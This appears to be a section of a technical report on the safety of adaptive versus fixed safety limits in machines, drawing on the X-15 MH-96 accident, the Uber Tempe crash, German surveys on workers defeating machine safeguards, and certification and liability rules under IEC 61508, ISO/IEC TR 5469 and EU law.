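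An adaptive machine that chooses its safety limit by classifying the situation can fail in the same way as Uber's software, although that software was not adjusting a safety limit. Designers of such a machine would have to make sure it keeps its earlier measurements when the classification changes.

### What monitors miss

A monitor can catch some of these errors. In the snow example, it would have to catch 98 percent of the wrong readings to reduce the unsafe share from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷. A monitor that missed only 1 percent would reduce it to 5 × 10⁻⁸. But if one in ten wrong readings had a cause that also defeated this monitor, such as slush covering both sensors, it would miss about 11 percent, and the unsafe share would be 5.5 × 10⁻⁷.

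To find such connections, Bansal and colleagues draw the machine's software as a graph, in which each arrow can carry a fault from one function to the next with some probability. If two faulty functions feed the route planner, and their faults get through with probabilities f₁ and f₂, the planner fails with probability

f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂.

With f₁ = f₂ = 0.5, that is 75 percent. The graph also helps engineers decide what a monitor may use. A function upstream of the obstacle detector, such as one that cleans up the camera image, can pass the same fault to the detector and the monitor. A function downstream of the detector is affected by the detector's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues favour different algorithms or different kinds of sensor to avoid shared design faults.

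Some monitors instead use a neural network's estimate of its own uncertainty. Such estimates help only if they are higher when the network is wrong. Suppose the car shortens its gap only when the network estimates at least a 99.9 percent probability that the road is dry. If 40 of every 100 wrong readings still pass this test, the unsafe share falls only from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. Engineers can raise the threshold, but the car will then keep the longer gap on more dry roads too. They have to compare high-confidence readings with the actual road surface to find out how many are wrong.

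Schneider and colleagues define uncertainty as the likelihood that an output deviates from the correct one "in a particular way". The direction of the error matters for the car because its gap becomes too short only when it mistakes snow for a dry road. They regard two problems as unsolved: identifying which risk factors matter, and combining them into a boundary between safe and unsafe situations.

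Experiments suggest that monitors can miss a lot when conditions differ from those their designers modelled. With a short prediction time, Jäger and colleagues' monitor kept the delivery robot within its limit in simulation but not in physical tests. With Tsai and Hariri's additional check on planning faults, about half the simulated missions that would have failed without it still failed. The researchers introduced the faults deliberately in both experiments, so the results do not give a miss rate for ordinary use. The checks they tested were also conventional, so a learned estimate of uncertainty would need its own tests on real roads.

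The absence of an alert from a monitor is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The software in Uber's car reported no sensor or system failure during the fatal trip.

### The loss of an X-15 in 1967

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew to the edge of space. Two of the three aircraft used control settings that the pilot selected. The third had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. On 15 November 1967 this aircraft broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only fatal flight accident, as of 2014, in an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control.

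The MH-96 adjusted its gain, which determines how far the control surfaces move to correct a given error. The gain has to be high in thin air, where the surfaces have little effect, but the same gain makes the aircraft unstable in dense air. The MH-96 was designed to raise the gain until the surfaces began to tremble slightly, then hold it near that point, without measuring air density.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports substantial benefits. The aircraft responded in nearly the same way over most of its operating range, and the engineers did not need to know its aerodynamics precisely in advance. During re-entry, the MH-96 adaptive system damped oscillations earlier than the fixed settings did. In a simulator, it gave pilots acceptable control of versions of the aircraft that they could not fly unaided. It also masked changes in the aircraft,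 and pilots generally did not notice when an electronic component failed. They appreciated the automatic corrections but were uncomfortable losing familiar cues, such as the trim change when the landing gear came down.

The method worked only if the controller detected the trembling correctly. Electrical noise or a sharp stick movement could make it lower the gain at the wrong time. The gain also determined when the controller engaged the small rockets that steered the aircraft in near-vacuum, so during development a sharp stick movement could briefly disconnect them. Engineers fixed the disconnections with a filter and new switching logic.

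The opposite error, raising the gain too far, was more dangerous. The controller could make this error when a large, slow command saturated the electronics and hid the trembling. The surfaces then swung back and forth as fast as their actuators could move them, and the oscillation sustained itself.

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, traces the trouble on Adams's flight to an experiment on the wingtip. About a minute after launch, the experiment's motor began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams reported warning lights, but ground control continued the flight and told him he was on course. The controllers had no display of his heading, and the aircraft was slowly turning sideways. It entered a spin at about 230,000 feet while flying at five times the speed of sound.

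The aircraft came out of the spin upside down, in a steep dive at 118,000 feet. In its history of the programme, NASA (2023) judges that Adams still had a good chance of rolling upright and landing. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to oscillate, and it failed to reduce its gain as the air grew denser. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so when one axis saturated, there was no control over the other. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after the oscillation began, under forces of more than 15 g.

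The original accident board attributed the loss of heading to distraction, a misread instrument display and possible vertigo. Barshi and colleagues instead blame the electrical disturbance and find no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the experiments. They think he would very likely have survived if ground control had aborted the flight. But they agree with the board that the adaptive controller caused the break-up. They add that Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by switching the MH-96 off when he took manual control, as the procedure required.

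The adaptive controller therefore probably made a survivable emergency fatal, though it did not start the emergency. Its installation was partly to blame. NASA notes that engineers had fitted the MH-96 to an existing mechanical system that let the pilot give larger commands than the controller's electronics could handle.

The fatal X-15-3 accident is not enough to establish whether adaptive controllers are more dangerous on average. The X-15s made 199 flights, 65 of them with the adaptive MH-96 controller. If both kinds of controller had been equally dangerous, a single fatal accident would have had about a one-in-three chance of involving the adaptive aircraft. That aircraft also flew most of the highest missions. According to *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), the accident's lessons about the trade-off between stability and performance led the field towards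 adaptive systems designed to be stable.

### Safeguards that workers switch off

A fixed safety function gives no protection while it is switched off. German accident insurers have twice asked people who work in or supervise factories how often workers defeat safeguards, for example by removing a guard or bridging its switch. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) reports a survey of 940 people about metalworking. On average, respondents estimated that nearly 37 percent of safeguards were temporarily or permanently out of action. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), reports a survey of 839 people in many industries between 2020 and 2022. These respondents estimated that 27.2 percent of machines had defeated safeguards, 17.2 percent temporarily and 10 percent permanently.

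These figures do not establish an improvement, because one survey counted safeguards and the other counted machines. In wood and metalworking, the newer estimate was 39.6 percent of machines. Most respondents nevertheless believed that defeating safeguards had become less common over the previous ten years. Both surveys collected estimates rather than inspecting a random sample of machines.

Even so, disabled safeguards may matter more than the failures that engineers calculate. Suppose a guard fails on one demand in 1,000, but workers have permanently disabled it on 10 percent of machines. If dangerous events are equally common on all machines, the guard fails to protect people on about 10.1 percent of demands, too many even for level 1. An adaptive guard might fail on one demand in 100, but if workers disabled it on only 5 percent of machines, it would fail to protect people on about 6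 percent of demands.

About a quarter of the DGUV respondents knew of an accident caused by a defeated safeguard, either in their own company or in one they supervised. DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) reports an expert estimate that defeated safeguards cause over a quarter of accidents at machines, and EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) puts the number of injuries at about 10,000 a year. These numbers also depend on judgement. When Apfeld and colleagues did their study, German accident statistics did not record whether anyone had defeated a safeguard.

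Worst-case design is only partly responsible for workers defeating safeguards. Saving time, pressure to perform and higher output made up 43 percent of the reasons in the 2006 survey. *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022) likewise attributes most defeating to protective designs that hinder the work. But the problem is worst with movable guards, such as interlocked doors. Of the DGUV respondents, 45 percent said workers defeat these frequently or permanently, compared with 15 percent for light barriers, pressure-sensitive mats and similar devices. Workers most often defeat safeguards while clearing faults, setting up and repairing machines, when they need to see moving parts closely. A slow, safe mode for these jobs might help more than a protective field that changes size.

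Of the remedies in the survey, respondents most often chose "intelligent safeguards" (72 percent), which include cameras that can tell people from machinery, followed by a clear commitment by management (67 percent). Where managers tolerated the defeating of safeguards, respondents estimated that it had happened on 33 percent of machines, compared with 23 percent elsewhere. Better sensors would not remove managers' tolerance as a cause.

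### A car that held back its brakes

Designers face a similar temptation when a cautious car brakes for hazards that do not exist. Suppose a car meets a real emergency once every 10,000 hours and brakes for a false one once every 100 hours. About 99 of every 100 emergency stops are then unnecessary, and each one may cause a rear-end collision in traffic.

Uber responded to false alarms by delaying the brakes. Its software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or more abruptly than a set limit. It then waited one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The software didn't warn the operator when this pause began, although Uber relied on the operator to intervene.

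After the pause, the car braked hard only if it could avoid the collision completely within its limits. An emergency by definition required more than those limits allowed, so the car could do this only if the situation had changed, for instance if the pedestrian had moved. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It did not brake hard to make an unavoidable impact less severe, although slowing from 44 to 30 mph would remove more than half of a car's kinetic energy.

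At 44 mph, a car braking within Uber's limits needs about 41 m to stop. Without braking, it covers that distance in 2.1 seconds, so the software could have stopped the car without declaring an emergency if it had detected the danger at least 2.1 seconds before impact. But 2.5 seconds before impact, it still predicted that the woman would travel along the next lane. By the time it detected that a collision was imminent, it was too late to stop within the limits, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

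The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber had deactivated both. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection. It determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's distraction by her phone, and concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

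The Uber crash offers a fair argument for each side. Complex perception failed after Uber had switched off a simpler system, which supports fixed safety functions, but false alarms had led Uber to suppress the brakes, which supports adaptation. Together, these points suggest that a car needs a separate emergency brake with so few false alarms that nobody wants to disable it. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's systems on and let its own software use the hardest braking within its limits to soften an impact.

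### Hotter than the assumed worst case

A fixed limit on a power line can be wrong even if no one interferes with it. FERC's *Managing Transmission Line Ratings* (2022), the published text of Order 881, explains that static and seasonal ratings usually understate a line's capacity but overstate it when the air is hotter than the engineers assumed, and the line may then overload. Great River Energy's winter rating, for example, was on average higher than the air temperature justified.

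Suppose engineers rate a power line by assuming an air temperature of 40 °C and limiting the wire to 90 °C. At full rated current, the wire is then 50 degrees hotter than the air. If the air reaches 45 °C, the wire settles at about 95 °C, provided it loses heat in proportion to the temperature difference. The static rating is then about 5 percent too high.

A weather-based rating makes the same error if the forecast is 5 degrees too low. A forecast for the next hour is usually much more accurate than a seasonal assumption, but its errors may matter more often, because a static rating for very hot air leaves a large margin on most days, while an adaptive rating leaves little margin on any day when the line is full. An operator can allow for this by adding the usual forecast error to the forecast. Adding 3 degrees would reduce the capacity of the line in this example by about 3 percent and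 let it tolerate any forecast up to 3 degrees too low.

### When to relax a limit

Engineers can make adaptation safer by having the machine tighten a limit at a single sign of danger but relax it only with independent evidence. If that evidence is missing or contradictory, the machine keeps the strict limit.

The table applies this to the snow example. It assumes that a second sensor misses 1 percent of the first one's errors and that each sensor wrongly reports snow in 2 percent of dry hours. It also assumes that the air is below 3 °C in 99 percent of the snowy hours the first sensor misreads and in 20 percent of dry hours.

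| When the car may use the short gap | Share of all hours with too short a gap on snow | Share of dry hours with the short gap |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| One sensor reports a dry road | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% |
| Two independent sensors report a dry road | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 96% |
| Two sensors report a dry road, but a tenth of errors affect both | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 96% |
| One sensor reports a dry road and the air is above 3 °C | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 78% |

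Adding a second sensor reduces capacity very little, but its value depends on how independent it is of the first, which is hard to verify. Using the thermometer means keeping the longer gap during about a fifth of dry hours, but engineers can check it easily, and it usually lengthens the gap before the car reaches the snow. To prevent repeated switching, the car could also wait for several minutes of consistent readings before shortening the gap.

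Falling back on a strict limit is harder when no single setting is safe in all conditions. The X-15 needed a high gain in thin air and a low one in dense air. The pilot's fallback was to switch off the adaptive controller, which Adams apparently forgot to do under a very heavy workload. An automatic fallback would not have depended on his memory, but engineers would have had to choose a suitable gain for each stage of the flight.

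Designers who prefer fixed limits can still monitor the assumptions behind them. A grid operator could keep a static rating and lower it whenever the air is hotter than assumed. A car with a fixed 100 m gap could slow down when it detects ice. In both cases the system can only become more cautious, so a missed warning leaves it no less safe than the fixed design. False warnings would still reduce capacity somewhat, and a car that slowed abruptly without reason could endanger the traffic behind it. Monitoring can also check whether someone has defeated a safeguard, and DGUV counts control systems that do this as intelligent safeguards.

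### Data that would settle the question

A fair comparison of adaptive and worst-case designs needs the same measure of harm for both. Injuries per unit of work would be better than injuries per hour, because a slower machine must run longer to produce the same output.

For adaptive machines, companies would have to measure the true conditions separately and record how often a wrong reading relaxed a limit, how long the error lasted and whether the monitor detected it. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car misreads fewer than one snowy hour in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 snowy hours without an error. If it snows during 5 percent of driving hours, that means 600,000 hours of driving, or 18 months for 1,000 cars that each drive 400 hours a year. The same fleet would need 75 years to show that the unsafe share of driving hours is below 10⁻⁷. Engineers would need a much larger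 fleet or good evidence that two sensors fail independently.

For fixed limits, the missing figures are how often conditions exceed the assumed worst case, how many accidents unnecessary stops cause and how often people defeat the safeguards. How often people defeat them would be fairly easy to measure. Factories could randomly assign conventional and adaptive safeguards to similar machines, and inspectors could check them without warning. If workers permanently defeated 10 percent of the conventional safeguards and 5 percent of the adaptive ones, about 430 machines in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Accident investigators would also have to record whether each safeguard was working, whether anyone had defeated it and what conditions the machine had detected.

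## What certifiers and laws allow

The safety standard IEC 61508 advises against some techniques that adaptive machines need, which is slightly less strict than Trapp and Schneider's claim that safety standards "even prohibit" some of them. Part 3, which covers software, grades design techniques for each integrity level, and two of these techniques concern adaptation. One is dynamic reconfiguration, which rearranges a system after a fault so that it can keep working, and the other is the use of artificial intelligence to correct faults. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, report that both are graded "NR", not recommended, at levels 2 to 4. At level 1 the standard is neutral, as *AI at work* (2021) notes for AI.

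### What "not recommended" means

A developer may still use a technique with this grade. The developer should set out the reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor, according to *Is It Necessary To Choose Techniques And Measures From Those Recommended*, a help page from the factory automation maker Omron.

In practice this can come close to a ban, because the assessor may disagree. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition, which is still in force, as not permitting AI at all. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) describes the nuclear standard IEC 60880 and the avionics standard DO-178C as banning AI at high integrity levels.

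Assessors also have good reasons to be hard to persuade. Lundteigen explains why AI makes it difficult to achieve the properties that IEC 61508 expects of safety software. Engineers write down what conventional software has to do, but the specification of a trained network is only implicit in its training data. They cannot review the network as they would ordinary code, and it may behave unexpectedly in situations missing from the data. A developer who wants an exception needs other evidence on each of these points.

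The two entries also cover less than their names suggest. Braband and Schäbe point out that the standard treats AI and reconfiguration as reactions to faults inside the control system. The entry on fault correction does not obviously apply to a network that recognises pedestrians, because that is the system's ordinary job. By the same reasoning, the entry on reconfiguration does not obviously apply to a robot that recalculates its top speed from its measured braking, because the robot is running the same program with different numbers. But a car that replaces a disturbed sensor with a software estimate does reconfigure itself after a fault, so the reconfiguration entry fits well.

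Engineers also disagree about what to do when a standard does not mention a technology. ISO 26262, the road vehicle standard, does not mention AI. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* concludes that the standard therefore allows AI, while Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* suggests that car makers would in theory have to use IEC 61508 instead. ISO has since published separate guidance on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800.

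### The next edition

The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the third edition of IEC 61508. Voting on Part 3 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026). The grades for AI and dynamic reconfiguration may change, since both entries were under review in 2024, but neither is in IEC's list of the main changes.

The review is connected with ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions. The Bureau of Indian Standards republished its text as India's national edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop class I software under existing safety standards. Class II software needs additional methods, and nobody has yet identified adequate methods for class III.

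These classes now affect what the main standard covers. According to the draft scope on the British standards body BSI's page *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the third edition applies to class I software, and to class II software only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469. For class III, engineers can use integrity levels for the hardware that runs the software, but the standard does not cover the software itself.

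TR 5469 only gives information, whereas TS 22440 will set requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, TS 22440 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI tools for developing safety functions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* records that the third part, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, expect the specification to lead to a European standard and then to a harmonised one, which manufacturers can follow to show that they comply with EU law.

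TR 5469 also describes an arrangement much like Simplex, in which a supervisory component guards a trained network. Myklebust and colleagues present an extension in which a person supervises the network and engineers retrain and re-verify it offline before the new version replaces the old one. Among adaptive designs, standards committees have therefore gone furthest towards accepting the simple safety core.

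### Switching, calculating and learning

The evidence a certifier needs depends on how the machine adapts. A tractor that slows to 6 km/h when a speed sensor fails is switching between modes that engineers checked before the tractor went on sale. A robot that calculates its top speed from its measured braking is setting a limit by a fixed rule. A robot that adjusts its behaviour after near misses in one factory is learning after release, so it comes to differ from every other robot of the same model.

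Switching is the easiest to certify if there are few modes, because an assessor can examine every mode and every switch between them. In 2019 the German electrical industry association ZVEI found that no standard described running a machine for a limited time in a degraded condition after a fault. It also found that doing so did not conflict with the aims of the EU's Machinery Directive or with IEC 61508. The manufacturer has to plan for the degraded mode and document it.

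Some industries already use calculated limits routinely. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, incorporated the rules on speed and separation monitoring from ISO/TS 15066. A robot may therefore use its current speed to calculate how far it must stay from a person. FERC requires calculated ratings for power lines. An assessor can check such a formula once, but must then check whatever supplies its inputs.

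Learning after release is much harder to accept. TR 5469 warns that continuous improvement undermines verification, because the software's behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. It distinguishes the learning of an individual robot, which it counts as dynamic reconfiguration, from regular updates that the manufacturer manages. If 1,000 robots each learn for themselves, they soon run 1,000 different programs, and engineers can learn little about the rest by testing one. A manufacturer that instead collects the robots' data and releases a new version every month has 12 programs a year to test.

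| Rules | Switching among checked modes | Calculating a limit by a fixed rule | Learning after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, 2010 edition | Not recommended at levels 2 to 4 if it reconfigures the system after a fault | Ordinary safety software | Not specifically covered; AI for fault correction not recommended at levels 2 to 4 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Allowed within limits from the manufacturer's risk assessment | Same | Outside body must assess learned safety functions |
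| EU AI Act | No special rule unless AI does the switching | No special rule unless AI supplies the limit | No new assessment for changes that the provider specified in advance |
| European aviation guidance on machine learning | Ordinary certification rules | Ordinary certification rules | Outside its scope |
| US medical device law | Part of the original review | Part of the original review | Allowed within an authorised plan |

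### Europe's machinery law

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. In their *Joint industry position*, industry associations asked the European Commission to postpone the assessment procedure for AI systems by at least 24 months. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, but EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), published three days later, still gives the January date. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* adds that manufacturers have no transition period in which they may choose between the old law and the new one.

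The regulation lists high-risk products that need stricter assessment. Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* explains that the list now includes safety components, and machines with built-in safety systems, that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning". Manufacturers cannot certify these products themselves. Nemko's *EU Machinery Regulation* notes that an independent organisation, called a notified body, has to assess them.

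The rules are less clear for a network that stopped learning before sale. Nemko treats any AI system with a safety function as high-risk. But a frozen network does not evolve while the machine is in use, so a manufacturer could argue that the wording does not cover it. The learned monitor in the Korean soldering cell would raise this question if Neuromeka sold it in Europe as a safety function.

Under another clause in the regulation as adopted in 2023, manufacturers of all control systems must establish the limits of the safety functions in their risk assessment. Neither an operator nor the machine itself may change the settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning.

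Read very strictly, this would forbid almost any relaxation of a limit, since the machine might be wrong about its situation. A more workable interpretation is that the manufacturer's formula is the rule. A warehouse robot could then raise its top speed from 2.8 to 3.7 m/s because its brakes are good without altering the rule, but it would alter the rule if it learned a new formula from experience. This interpretation allows much of dynamic risk management, provided the manufacturer can show that the formula and its inputs are reliable enough. Notified bodies and courts have not yet settled which interpretation applies.

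Extra rules apply to self-evolving machines. They must stay within their defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must also record data on its safety-related decisions, which must be kept for a year.

### The AI Act and changes planned in advance

An AI system that detects people near a machine could fall under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The July 2026 amendments address this overlap. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly, which had to consider the amendments because EU machinery law applies there, they better integrate the AI Act's requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

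The AI Act of 2024 allows for systems that keep learning. A substantial change to a high-risk system normally requires a new assessment, but a change does not count as substantial if the provider specified and documented it in the first assessment. The provider therefore has to know beforehand what the system may learn and how much its performance may change.

US medical device law has a similar arrangement. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests that each must pass and their effects on risk. For example, a manufacturer of software that finds bleeding in brain scans might get permission to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided it still finds at least 95 percent of cases in a test set. The manufacturer could then release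 the new version without another application, but it could not extend the software to a different disease. The FDA has authorised devices with such plans.

TR 5469 includes the same idea as a model change protocol, which engineers define during safety planning. For the warehouse robot, a protocol might let engineers replace the software that estimates braking with a retrained version if the new version does not dangerously overestimate braking in any of 30,000 recorded stops. Passing this test would show with 95 percent confidence that such errors occur in fewer than one stop in 10,000.

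That confidence falls if engineers keep submitting new versions until one passes. A version that is only slightly too unreliable has a 5 percent chance of passing. If they submit 20 such versions, each tested on fresh recordings, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. If they reuse the same recordings, they may also unintentionally tune the software to the test. A sound protocol would limit the number of attempts or make the test harder each time.

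European aviation guidance is more restrictive. According to Myklebust and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes AI that assists people, AI that works with them and AI that operates autonomously. Its 2024 guidance covers only the first two, and only models that engineers train before approval and then freeze, so it would not cover a controller that learned in flight. A conventional adaptive controller like the X-15's, which adjusts its gain by a fixed rule, is not machine learning in this sense, but its designers would still have to satisfy the ordinary certification rules.

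### Certifying the argument

If the tables in a standard do not fit a machine, its developers can write a safety case that argues directly from the hazards. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends this for AI. It also discusses having committees write new tables of techniques for each kind of AI, but calls it doubtful that anyone could show those techniques to be as effective as the established ones, for example at level 4. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the British engineering institution IET, likewise finds a gap between AI methods and conventional good practice that developers will have to fill with other safety arguments.

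Braband and Schäbe, who work for Siemens Mobility and the certifier TÜV Rheinland, propose giving the learned component part of the budget for random dangerous failures. They illustrate the calculation with a program that sorts objects into two groups by one measurement. The same method works for a road sensor. Suppose its grip readings follow normal distributions, with an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05 on snow, and an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1 on dry roads. If the car reports a dry road whenever the reading is above 0.45, the probability that it misreads snow is

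1 − Φ((0.45 − 0.2)/0.05) = 1 − Φ(5) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It misreads a dry road as snow about once in 4,300 readings, so it loses very little capacity.

This apparently excellent result depends on knowing the distribution far from the average, where engineers have hardly any data. If the standard deviation on snow is really 0.055, the car misreads snow almost ten times as often. Braband and Schäbe call their own example academic because it assumes that the engineers have the right model. They would make examining the model the assessor's main task. The alternative is to rely on experience in service, but they too find that enough failure-free hours are hard to accumulate.

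Engineers normally analyse a design before release and show that it is safe under certain assumptions. In 2007, John Rushby proposed what he called just-in-time certification, in which an adaptive system could use the same kinds of analysis while running, to construct its next configuration or to monitor whether the assumptions still hold. The certifier would approve the method in advance, and the system would apply it to configurations that nobody had listed. ConSerts are a more limited version, since their engineers write every possible guarantee beforehand.

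Like the runtime analysis Trapp describes, this leaves fewer configurations to check in advance, but engineers also have to verify the analysis software, which must finish in time.

Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases in 2015. In an ordinary safety case, engineers might claim that a robot's braking deceleration falls below 2 m/s² in fewer than one stop in 10,000, and support this with pre-release tests. In a dynamic safety case, software checks the claim against records from robots in service. If the records cast doubt on the claim, a rule determines the response, such as lowering the speed limit or calling an engineer.

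Somebody has to decide how many weak stops should trigger an alarm. If the true rate is exactly one weak stop in 10,000, an alarm set at three or more per 10,000 stops would go off by chance in 8 percent of batches. Setting it at five would reduce false alarms to 0.4 percent of batches, but it would take longer to detect brakes that had deteriorated. The designers could again make a limit easier to tighten than to relax, by setting a low threshold for slowing down and requiring a person to approve any increase in speed.

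Researchers at the University of York have published step-by-step guidance for building such arguments. AMLAS (2021) covers machine-learning components, from safety requirements and training data to deployment. SACE (2022) covers the whole autonomous system. Developers who follow it define the conditions the machine is meant for and show what happens when it leaves them. Adaptive machines need this analysis because their relaxed limits are safe only in the conditions they have recognised.

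These methods have had unequal success outside research. Safety cases are routine in the nuclear industry, manufacturers sell robots with speed and separation monitoring, and the FDA has authorised medical devices with plans for later changes. Just-in-time certification and dynamic safety cases appear to have remained research proposals, and no well-known certified product seems to rely on either. In 2020 Braband and Schäbe knew of no complete published safety argument for any AI application.

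### The cost of reopening a certificate

An engineer who changes only a fixed limit may still have to repeat much of the safety work. For example, Lundteigen writes that changing a setpoint, the value at which a safety function acts, may require engineers to revise the original hazard and risk assessment.

The assessor's visit is probably a small part of the expense. Lundteigen writes that a functional safety assessment in process plants takes one or two people a few days to prepare and one or two days on site, which comes to four to ten person-days if preparation takes three days. The larger costs come from repeating the analysis and tests, stopping production and correcting whatever the assessor finds. Trapp and Schneider report that in avionics these costs can equal or exceed the cost of the original certification, even after a small change. The studies that measured the productivity of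 robot cells give no comparable figure.

In a survey of German robot integrators, the companies that assemble robots into working cells, three-quarters of respondents said that safety standards limit performance, but only 32 percent thought it worthwhile to use data to reassess a cell that was already running. Integrators usually earn their money by building cells, so they may value later output less than the factory does.

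Suppose a cell produces €200,000 of value a year. A 9 percent gain, the average in the two factories that Bajrami and colleagues studied, would be worth €18,000. If the new assessment costs €15,000 and a week of downtime costs €4,000, the change pays for itself in about 13 months. But if the factory rearranges the cell twice a year and has to repeat the assessment each time, it spends €38,000 a year to gain €18,000.

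An adaptive rule could help here if one certificate covered all the layouts. At €60,000, it would pay for itself in a little over three years and would need no further assessments. It would be a poor investment for a cell that never changes, because the factory could choose a better fixed field before production starts. Certification costs therefore favour fixed limits in stable factories and may favour adaptation in those that often rearrange their machines.

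### Who is responsible for a relaxed limit

Suppose the warehouse robot has 2 m of clear floor ahead and has raised its speed limit to 3.7 m/s, but has not detected that a heavy pallet has reduced its braking to 2.5 m/s². At that speed it needs 2.7 m to stop, so it hits a worker at 1.9 m/s. At its old fixed limit of 2.8 m/s, it would have stopped after 1.6 m.

If the robot followed its original rule, the manufacturer is the obvious party to hold responsible for the injury. The Machinery Regulation defines a substantial modification as one that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, requiring further protective measures. A planned increase in speed does not meet this definition. The worker's lawyer could also point out that a simpler, well-known design would have prevented the injury.

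Under the regulation, a company that makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that those who modify machinery will have to assess the risk. A factory could therefore be responsible as a manufacturer if it raised the robot's maximum speed in the software or retrained the braking estimate on its own data. If it only loaded a pallet heavier than the instructions allowed, responsibility would depend on whether the factory had failed in its duties as an employer and whether the manufacturer should have expected the overloading.

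Combinations of machines from different manufacturers are harder to judge. In the ConSert example, the baler's maker accepts responsibility for the combination of baler and tractor. If a false guarantee from the tractor caused an accident, the baler's maker could recover the cost from the tractor's maker only if the machines had recorded which guarantees they exchanged and when.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes such records more important. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. When deciding whether a product was defective, courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that a defect appeared later if the defect came from software it still controlled. If a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective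 unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

A human supervisor may also be held responsible. After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, although the car had given her no warning of its braking delay. The IET recommends that the responsibilities of a system's owners and users be clearly stated and understood. The manufacturer of a machine that relaxes its own limits would have to ensure that the operator is told when a limit changes and has enough time to react, or design the machine so that its safety does not depend on the operator.
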